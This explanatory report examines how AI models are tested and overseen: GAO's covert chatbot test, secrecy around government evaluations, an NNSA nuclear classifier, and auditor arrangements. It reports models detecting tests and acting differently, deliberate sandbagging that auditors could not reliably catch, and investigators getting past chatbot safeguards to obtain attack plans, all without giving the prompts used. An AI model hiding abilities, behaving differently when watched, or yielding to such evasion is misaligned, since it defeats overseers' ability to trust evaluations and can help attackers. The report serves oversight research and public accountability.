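Testers can correct for evaluation awareness in several ways. The simplest is to make the test more realistic, with real code, ordinary mistakes and requests copied from actual use. This removes obvious clues, such as a fictional company with an implausibly convenient secret. But realistic scenarios take time to build, and newer models may detect clues that older ones did not.

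Testers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its awareness of being tested. They find the pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from real use and counteract it while the model works. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, checked the method on a case with a known answer. They trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it believed it was being tested. When they suppressed that belief, the model wrote as it would in real use. Anthropic did something similar with Sonnet 4.5 and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. But a harmless coding habit that researchers trained into a model may be easier to expose than something the model picked up by itself. Interfering with a model's internals can also disturb more than the targeted belief.

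Models might also hide abilities on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team at UK AISI trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. In separate experiments, further training on a single correct answer consistently restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The study tested the testers' own methods against known cases, and its results are a good reason to doubt any statement that a test has ruled out sandbagging.

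Sometimes an honest tester gives no verdict where a less careful one could report a pass. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further work.

### GAO's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried covert testing, which means testing the product the public gets without telling the company, so the test doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that threatened national security or the economy. GAO dated its report October 16, 2026, and released it on November 18.

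The investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose the four most widely used American platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They tested the consumer versions of the time, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as the GPT-5 series, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. The two scenarios were a bombing intended to kill many people and sabotage of the power grid intended to damage the economy. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. The report refers to the platforms only by letter, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

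All four platforms applied safeguards, including refusals, deletions and account suspensions, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each platform then supplied usable information, including targets, locations and methods, in less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The investigators checked the material through research, surveillance of the proposed sites and interviews with experts, and judged the plans "largely viable". They did not try every instruction, and changed some checks for safety. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes one mistake they found, a proposed date that did not match the intended event. Other answers contained inaccurate maps and failed to account for physical barriers, such as high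 walls that would have made the targets hard to see. A real attacker might have noticed these mistakes or failed because of them.

The investigators also assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, not just the platforms' answers, MeriTalk reports. OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from the rest. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had in the end provided information that could be used in an attack. The safeguards failed, but the test does not fully support Hassan's summary that a terrorist could log on and "walk away with a concrete playbook", because experienced federal investigators helped put the plans together.

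Anthropic made the most important objections to the method. It argued that there were too few trials for statistical significance, that the test captured only one moment, and that it could not support comparisons between platforms. GAO agreed with all three. It tested each platform once, in one scenario, and one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% upwards. But one success is enough to show that a determined user could get past the safeguards, just as one complete takeover was enough for UK AISI to show that Mythos was capable of one. According to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), Anthropic could not verify GAO's particular results but did not dispute that a persistent tester could obtain harmful material by lying about the reason for asking.

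Anthropic also pointed out that GAO had not measured what the same people could have done without AI. Testers call the difference AI makes "uplift". According to CBS News, the report acknowledged that the details "were not novel" and that many were already on the internet. GAO nevertheless wrote that the platforms had completed in hours plans that could have taken weeks or months. It did not time anyone using an ordinary search engine, and when Anthropic raised the point, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope. The claim about speed is plausible, but it is the investigators' estimate, not a test result. Without the comparison, nobody knows how often the test would wrongly indicate added danger, because an ordinary search might also have produced a "largely viable" plan.

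The companies' other replies were mostly about improvements. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened every layer of its system since the tests. It also argued that GAO's paid American accounts were moderated differently because they carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones. That policy may be sensible, but an attacker in the United States can also pay for an account.

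OpenAI supplied the most detail. It used GPT-6 Astra to rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses, and according to IBTimes UK the newer model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that OpenAI thought three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and that Astra refused the prompts behind them. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Rerunning old requests is also a weak test, because the investigators had adapted them to the old model, and a real attacker would adapt to the new one. Adaptation can matter a lot, as in the hijacking tests, where tailored attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

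By OpenAI's own standard, only three of ChatGPT's 325 responses were unacceptable, less than 1%, yet GAO still got what it wanted. One company, which GAO did not name, said that of more than 300 prompts, a third had produced harmless answers, a third refusals and the rest redirections to something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who led the work at GAO, told FedScoop that this was "almost showing off their safeguards". But an attacker can ignore 300 refusals and use the few answers that help, so the share of bad requests a model refuses is a poor measure of protection. A report on safeguards should state how often a persistent user eventually succeeds.

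### What covert and arranged tests can each show

GAO had run covert tests for years before it applied the method to AI. *Investigative Operations*, its 2007 testimony to Congress, describes how investigators used counterfeit documents to carry radioactive material across the northern and southern US borders. According to the testimony, such tests showed how agencies coped with threats under "live" conditions. An agency that knows the date of a test can put its best people on duty. Similarly, an AI company that knows which accounts belong to testers could watch those accounts more closely, or give them a version with stricter filters than the public gets.

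A covert test also shows how the company responds to suspicious behaviour. In GAO's test, one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended, when a real attacker would already have had the information. Two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were deliberate safeguards or errors, because it could see only what an ordinary user sees. In an arranged test, officials could have asked for the company's logs to find out.

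Keeping a test secret from the company only partly addresses evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Requests from an ordinary account lack some of the signs of a formal test, and the company can't warn the model in advance. But the model may still detect the test if the scenario behind a request seems artificial.

Covert testing's biggest gap is that it cannot happen before release. By the time GAO published its report, the companies had replaced or updated the models it had tested in the spring. A faster office could test a product on launch day and repeat the test every month, but the public would already have the product. Covert testers also have to test with the safeguards on, so if a platform refuses every request, they can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it. Testers working by arrangement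 with the company can have the filters switched off, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. They can also read the model's reasoning, make hundreds of runs and keep a dangerous agent inside a sealed network.

Developers can usually fix problems more easily after an arranged test, because they can see exactly what went wrong. After a covert operation, GAO usually briefs the organisation it tested, shares the results and suggests remedies. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that GAO withheld its chatbot prompts from the published report so that nobody could copy them, and that Anthropic asked in its reply for any further detail that would let it reproduce the results. A company can fix a flaw found covertly only if it learns enough about it, and even then it may not finish the repair. HSToday reports that GAO reviewed covert tests at American airports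 and found that a new process for dealing with the weaknesses they exposed had not fully worked.

A pass in GAO's covert test would have been much weaker evidence than the failures it found. If one of the four platforms had refused throughout its single trial, the true success rate for such an attempt could still have been as high as 95%. Yet the company could have advertised that federal investigators had spent 12 hours trying to misuse its product and failed. GAO would have needed many more trials to support that kind of reassurance, with different investigators and several scenarios on every platform.

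## Judging tests whose results are confidential or classified

GAO published what its investigators found. Officials send the results of many other government tests of AI models privately to the developer or classify them, and the public learns at most that a test took place. Officials can have good reasons for this secrecy, and a secret test can be excellent, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a worthless test kept equally secret.

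### Why testers keep results secret

Detailed test results can serve as instructions for attackers. If testers publish a rewording that gets past a model's filters, every reader learns the trick, perhaps weeks before the developer has fixed the fault. Even a plain ranking can help criminals find which of ten models is best at breaking into networks, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide which one to steal. Readers could also use a published danger threshold to guess which defences officials expect to fail.

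Test items lose their value once developers can train on them. In December 2026 UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company with valuable research. The test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the institute plans to use it on other companies' models. If the institute had published the network's layout and the route through it, a developer could have trained its next model on the answer, even by accident, using text collected from the internet.

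Companies also reveal more when they expect discretion. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended keeping much of this evidence out of METR's public report. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that dislikes having its weaknesses published can stop taking part. Confidentiality may therefore get testers the access they need to find a danger, and finding it makes the public safer even if the testers don't publish it.

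Lastly, some dangers can be judged only by people who know secrets. The best-documented example concerns nuclear weapons.

### The nuclear-safeguards partnership

Since April 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to stop others from building them. Much of what NNSA's specialists know is classified, so they could not give the company a list of dangerous answers. Anthropic knew its model and how people used it, but its engineers could not reliably tell a dangerous answer from a harmless technical one. The company had also promised its users privacy.

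The two sides worked around this in stages. Anthropic placed a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment, where NNSA staff could question it freely. NNSA then wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about building weapons from one about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It controlled access to the list but did not classify it, so that engineers without security clearances could use it. Anthropic used the indicators to build a classifier that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. To test it, the company generated several hundred artificial conversations, which contained no real users' messages and no NNSA secrets.

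In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8% of the dangerous conversations with no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. The accuracy figure got the most publicity but is the least informative. The three figures are consistent only if roughly three quarters of the test conversations were dangerous, whereas hardly any are in ordinary use. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

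The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful, but they come from a small test. If the test included 100 harmless conversations and the classifier flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 false alarms in every million conversations. In real use, when events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear matters, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news, and Anthropic had to review related conversations together to identify these false alarms. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own testing team, who did not know it was running. This was in effect a very small covert test, and it is better evidence than the artificial conversations.

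Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a harder objection in Wired that October. She argued that if a model never learned sensitive nuclear material, its failure to produce any does not show that the government's questions were thorough. The same questions might miss the danger in a model that had learned it. Outsiders cannot settle this because the indicators are not public. They have to trust that NNSA's list covers what matters and that Anthropic reported the scores honestly.

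Even so, the secrets that made the partnership necessary did not prevent Anthropic from publishing a useful account of it. Anthropic named the agency, described the division of work, gave the error rates and called the testing preliminary. It did not publish what NNSA's experts found when they questioned Claude. The 96% figure applies only to a filter, so it is not evidence that the model itself lacks dangerous nuclear knowledge.

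### The American record in 2026

The US government has published much less about its tests under Executive Order 14409, and it began withdrawing information before the order was issued. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that the White House had told CAISI to remove the announcement while officials completed the order. The announcement had included only the fact that testing would happen and with whom, and no test results.

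In June, days after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, the Journal reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The sources said that the halt would last while agencies put the order into effect, and that CAISI was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that "numerous agencies" were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she gave no reason for the halt.

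A pause in publishing would be defensible while the government reorganises its testing, but the agencies finished the framework by August 1, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. Officials may think the order is not yet fully in effect, but they have not said publicly what would end the pause.

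*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and the framework itself was not, but that the White House would not release it. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson said that just because things were unclassified, officials were not obliged to "broadcast them to everyone". That is legally true, since agencies hold many unclassified documents that they never publish. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. The most familiar way for a test to lose its value is for developers to learn what is in it, and these developers had seen more than anybody else outside government. If the draft would not help them prepare for the tests, it is hard to see how publishing it would spoil the tests.

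The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, wrote to the White House to urge publication. Tim Harper, who works on election security there, told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interprets the law. The arguments for keeping test items secret don't apply to a legal interpretation. An attacker gains nothing from learning which statute lets officials delay a model's release, but companies and courts need to know it to tell whether the delay is lawful.

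#### The lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against what it regards as abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. It sued on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, sets out the group's argument that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release, and to which customers, under rules that neither Congress nor outside experts had seen. The group agreed that advanced models should be tested rigorously.

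By mid-September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had handed over the first records, 132 pages that were nearly all blacked out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He found little beyond the fact that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, told him that secret terms were "fertile ground for corruption" and for avoidable mistakes. The blacked-out pages contain no evidence for or against corruption.

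On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release anything more. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a little-known site that reviewed the government's letter, lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and adds that it came despite a September agreement between the two sides. El-Mallawany had said in September that she expected to agree on a production schedule. If that was the agreement, it may have covered when the government would answer but not what it would release.

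When the government refused, it had to supply a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. The index was more informative than the 132 pages.

| Records withheld | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, and privileged internal discussion |
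| Draft executive order of May 24, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged internal discussion |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The dates show that officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before the framework was finished. The reasons for secrecy vary in strength. Officials have an obvious reason to hide the partners' names, because an organisation with early access to a powerful hacking model is a tempting target, and the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. That reason does not apply to the number of partners or the criteria for choosing them. The draft order is an ordinary lawyers' document of a kind that governments of all parties keep private, but it was also the only record the government offered when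 asked for its legal authority.

The claim about the framework is the most puzzling, because the national-security exemption covers only properly classified material and Constantin had described the framework in August as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which American rules sometimes allow even after a request has arrived. Part of it may have been classified all along, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong. A judge could find out by reading the seven pages in private, as the Act permits, although American courts usually defer to officials on national security. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims in the documents it reviewed.

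### What can stay secret and what need not

The arguments for secrecy are strong for some kinds of information and weak for others. It helps to sort public statements about a test into levels, each of which includes everything in the levels above it.

| Level | What the public learns | What publishing it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | That a company submitted a model | Almost nothing |
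| Terms | The version, the danger tested for, the dates and the testing body | Gaps in what the testers covered |
| Result | The outcome, the testers' confidence in it and any action that followed | Which models are most worth stealing or misusing |
| Findings | The weaknesses the testers found | A way in, until the developer repairs it |
| Methods | The test items and how the testers scored them | Answers that developers can train on |

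Altman's remark about Astra in September was at the first level. UK AISI's announcement about Zero Energy reached the third and part of the fourth. The institute named both models and said that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, took just over five hours without human help. It also said that the network had no human defenders and that the models' usual safeguards were absent. It said its result was likely to err on the low side, calling it "a floor, not a ceiling", and admitted seeing behaviour that was new to it. The Jakarta Post could report all of this without revealing how to solve the test. This shows that a government body can publish a worrying result about a leading American model and keep its test items secret, though it does not prove that the announcement did no harm, since criminals could read it too.

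An American notice at the third level could be just as short. In an invented example, officials announce that they tested a named version for cyberattack skills from September 3 to 24 and that it exceeded their threshold. They add that the developer repaired two faults before release, but that nobody has retested the second repair. An attacker would gain little from this notice, but a journalist could check whether the tested version is the one on sale, work out how long the testing lasted, and ask about the second repair.

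Publishing the terms and results does give attackers some help. If testers disclose that they worked only in English, attackers will know to try another language. But attackers can easily discover such a gap themselves, while a hospital deciding whether to rely on the test cannot. Announcing that a model is restricted also reveals that it is powerful. Where that matters, officials could delay the notice until the developer has secured the model. Whatever they choose, they need to apply it to every model. If an office announces only good news, insiders who know this can infer bad news when it announces nothing, while everyone else is falsely reassured.

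De Mooy draws the line in almost the same place. She would let officials classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. At a minimum, she wants yearly unclassified statistics on how many models officials reviewed, for how long and with what outcomes, as well as summaries for Congress and a prompt public notice whenever a review ends in a restriction. The yearly figures would show whether the process ever restricts anything, but they would not help anyone judge a particular claim. If officials reviewed 12 models and cleared ten, ten companies could truthfully advertise that their models were cleared, and the other two could hint that theirs were too.

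#### Export controls

De Mooy's main evidence that this division works in national security is export controls, which have published limits and classified assessment methods. A known weakness of published limits is that companies can design products to stay under them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a legal chip that ran at 400 and was still powerful enough for training large AI models. The government took a year to close the gap. A secret limit would have been harder to design around, but companies would not have known which sales were lawful. Publication also let outsiders see the gap and press officials to close it.

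The comparison only partly fits AI. A chip's speed is printed on its data sheet, but a model's hacking skill is defined by the test used to measure it, so a published score would mean little to anyone who could not see the test. A list of the abilities that trigger a review, which De Mooy also proposes, would be more useful.

Export controls are also less open about individual decisions than her argument might suggest. American law generally keeps licence applications and their outcomes confidential, and the Commerce Department publishes only totals. That is a fair precedent for publishing yearly statistics on AI reviews, but it gives little support for announcing what happened to each model. AI reviews warrant more disclosure because companies and officials use them to reassure the public, whereas exporters seldom advertise a licence as proof that a product is safe. It is reasonable to expect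 a company that wants public credit for a review to let the public see the outcome.

#### GAO's withheld prompts

In its covert test of chatbots, GAO also published its findings but withheld its prompts and the platforms' names. Readers could not copy the prompts from the report, but a legislator still had most of the information needed to decide whether voluntary safeguards are enough.

When OpenAI and GAO disagreed about how much ChatGPT had contributed to the plans, readers couldn't judge between them without the withheld transcripts. The missing names mattered less, because one trial per platform could not support a comparison anyway. So the levels work well for judging whether a test was serious, but less well for settling a dispute about what it found, which requires someone other than the two parties to see the evidence.

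### Substitutes for publication

If the public can't see the evidence, someone they trust may be able to review it for them. There are several ways to arrange this, each with different weaknesses.

#### A second assessor with clearance

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a second assessor for the classified cyber assessments. The Department of Defense would designate some of its federally funded research centres for the role. These are private non-profit or university laboratories that work almost entirely for the government. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have staff with security clearances, secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they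 would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use.

The proposal would put an outside check on the NSA Director, who both sets and applies the standard. How much the check would add depends on how much the second assessor's methods differed from the NSA's. Suppose the NSA and a research centre would each miss 30 of every 100 dangerous models. If their mistakes were unrelated, nine would get past both. If the centre reran the NSA's benchmark, it would repeat most of the NSA's mistakes, and nearly 30 would get past both.

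The public would have to trust the centre and its sponsor. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so one department would be paying for both opinions. A centre that relies on the department for most of its income may hesitate to tell the NSA that its test is poor, and any disagreement it raised could remain classified. Involving such an organisation does not guarantee openness either. MITRE also leads Project Meridian, a Pentagon initiative on future military technology, whose advisory committee a federal judge described in November as "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). That case is unresolved and concerns open-meeting rules, not AI testing. The Pentagon set up the committee, so its secrecy is not necessarily MITRE's doing. But a research centre works on terms its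 sponsor sets, and a second assessment would reassure the public only if those terms let the centre announce whether it agreed with the first.

#### Closed briefings and inspectors general

Legislators can hear classified results behind closed doors. They are elected and control the budget, and members of both parties can attend. But officials choose what to tell them, and few members have staff who could spot an inadequate test from a summary. Those who do spot one may be unable to say so publicly. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew from classified briefings how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn of it, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining. The public found out two years later, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the bulk collection of telephone records. Legislators had been briefed on that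 programme for years with little effect, and Congress ended it only in 2015.

A briefing is most useful when it leads to a public statement, such as a joint letter from senior members of both parties saying that they have read the results of a particular review and whether they are satisfied. De Mooy wants unclassified summaries for Congress for this purpose. She also points to the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident. Officials could then no longer brief Congress only when they had good news.

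Inspectors general work inside federal agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, and they can usually see classified records. They can check the files to establish whether a test took place on the stated dates, whether officials changed the threshold after seeing a score, and whether anybody acted on a warning. One such office ran the 2015 airport tests, which were easy to judge because a screener either finds a hidden weapon or does not. Judging whether a cyber benchmark is hard enough takes specialists, and few inspectors general employ them. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as President Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025.

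De Mooy would require a reviewing agency that fails to report on time to notify an inspector general or Congress and to keep a public log of any extensions it has received. If the agency kept missing deadlines, its authority would lapse until Congress renewed it. This last step matters most because it penalizes the agency for continuing not to report.

#### Redacted reports

A redacted report can be nearly useless, like the 132 pages, or quite informative, like METR's work on Anthropic, although METR is not a government body and Anthropic had invited it. Under their terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic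 in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential facts, but readers could still see that METR did not fully share its view.

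METR's reports differ from the 132 pages more in who described the missing text than in how much was missing. METR had seen everything and could tell readers how much the gaps mattered. In the lawsuit, only the officials withholding the records described them.

Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, which is a lot to ask in this case. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently, but no other expert can see it. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A company could also use its right to redact to remove embarrassing material. METR could disclose that something was missing, but might have to be vague about what. A government tester could adopt these terms now, and an evaluator's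 right to say "our conclusion rests on evidence you cannot see" would be useful even in a classified programme.

#### Results fixed in advance and released later

Testers can also commit to the terms of a test before they start. They write down the version of the model, the danger they are testing for, the number of runs and the score that would count as a failure. They then publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string of characters computed from the text. The hash does not reveal the text, but any change to the text produces a different hash. After the test they do the same with the result. When they release both documents a year later, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that nobody has changed the threshold or the score since the hashes were published. The testers have to add some random characters to each document, because otherwise an outsider could compute the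 hash of "the model passed" and see whether it matched.

This method depends less than the others on the testers staying honest later. By the time the results are released, the developer has usually replaced the model and fixed its faults, so the findings are less dangerous to publish. The delay is also the main drawback, because the public has to decide whether to use the model long before it can read the results. A hash proves only that a document hasn't changed, not that the testers recorded the true score or that the test was any good. Dishonest testers could prepare two documents, one reporting a pass and one a failure, and later reveal whichever suited them, unless a public register allowed only one entry per test.

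The most likely failure is that nobody releases the documents. American law requires many clinical trials to register in advance and post their results, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked more than 4,000 trials whose results were due. About 41% had reported on time, and about 36% had not reported at all. The regulator could have fined the late sponsors but had not. Because the register listed every trial, three outside researchers could still count the missing results and name the sponsors responsible. Nobody can yet do this for government tests of AI models, because there is no public list of the tests.

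## Checking who controls the testers and what their findings can change

Even a complete public register of government tests would not show whether the testers were free to report what they found or whether anyone had to act on it.

A reader can check a tester's independence by asking who appoints its head, who pays for it, who can dismiss its staff and who can stop it from publishing. The answers show how well the tester could resist someone who wanted to alter a result, not whether anyone has altered one. A reader can also ask which result the people in control would dislike. A ministry that hopes to attract AI investment would dislike a finding that a leading company's model is dangerous, while a government in a quarrel with that company might dislike a finding that the model is safe.

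A public body can be part of the state and still be hard to pressure. The Treasury funds Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts and judges the government's tax and spending plans. But the Chancellor needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the office's leaders, and the law requires the office to publish its forecasts. Neither the American nor the British AI testing institute has comparable protection.

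### Control of the American centre

The executive branch created CAISSI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. An administration can therefore rename it, move it or change its leaders without a vote in Congress.

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was thought to be part of the reason. His supervising tests of his former employer's models would have been a fair concern, but agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the person out of the cases concerned. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, and the next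 director will know that the White House can remove them within days.

The reporting lines have also shifted. In October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns was removed. In November two former officials told AP that the White House arrangement was informal. The centre is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

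Cairncross then lost his own job. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story, quotes no official reason for the change, but a person familiar with it said that President Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials. His successor is Kirsten Davies, who had been chief information officer at the Defense Department. Because his role at CAISSI was informal, it is unclear whether she inherits it. Another possible supervisor is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump chose in October to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. The force's leaders were to report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

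AP reports that critics of the centre's move towards the White House fear officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions.

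Keeping testers close to political leaders has some merit, because a test that no decision-maker reads protects nobody. Britain offers some support for this view. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer judges that the institute has more influence across its government than the American centre has. But UK AISI has kept publishing, whereas White House involvement in the American centre has so far led to a director's removal and a halt to publication, with no increase in the centre's regular budget. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, though outsiders would struggle to notice while the findings stay private. The case for closeness would be stronger if the centre resumed publishing and officials cited its results when they acted.

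Congress could make the centre harder to abolish by passing the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's present duties into law and require a study of moving it out of NIST. Transformer reports that some legislators have considered moving it to the Department of Energy, State or Defense, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. But a statute may not protect the people who run the centre. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, although the law allows its members to be removed only for cause.

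### Control of the British institute

UK AISI has no statute of its own. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds it and whose ministers are accountable for it. Those ministers can decide which dangers it looks for. When they renamed it in February 2025, they also announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day, the department announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and in July it signed one with OpenAI. The institute therefore belongs to a department that wants good relations with companies whose models the institute tests.

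The institute's publications are some evidence of its freedom, since they include alarming results about models from both companies, but those results were awkward mainly for American firms. Publishing a finding that embarrassed British ministers, such as one about a model their own departments used, would be stronger evidence.

Developers have a different kind of control over the institute, because they decide whether it gets a model before release. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, The Next Web reported fears among British officials that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic had not explained its decision. In the same period, it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5. A tester that can lose access has a reason to word its reports gently. Nothing public suggests that UK AISI has softened its reports, or that Anthropic withheld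 the model to punish it for an earlier finding.

### Auditors whom the companies hire

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, each company is to have four layers of oversight: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, external auditors or evaluators, and an independent board committee that reads the reports of both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from hacking into systems. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and it leaves open the possibility that its terms will become law.

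The White House announced dates on December 3, after officials had met the companies, and CNA reported them.

| Date | What the companies are to have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired the external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

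The auditor is due a month before the standards, so it may start work without settled standards to audit against. The standards are also internal, so a company could write an undemanding one and truthfully announce that an outside auditor had found it compliant, much as the crime laboratories could satisfy a standard that set no limit on errors. According to AP, the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether companies carry out the accord.

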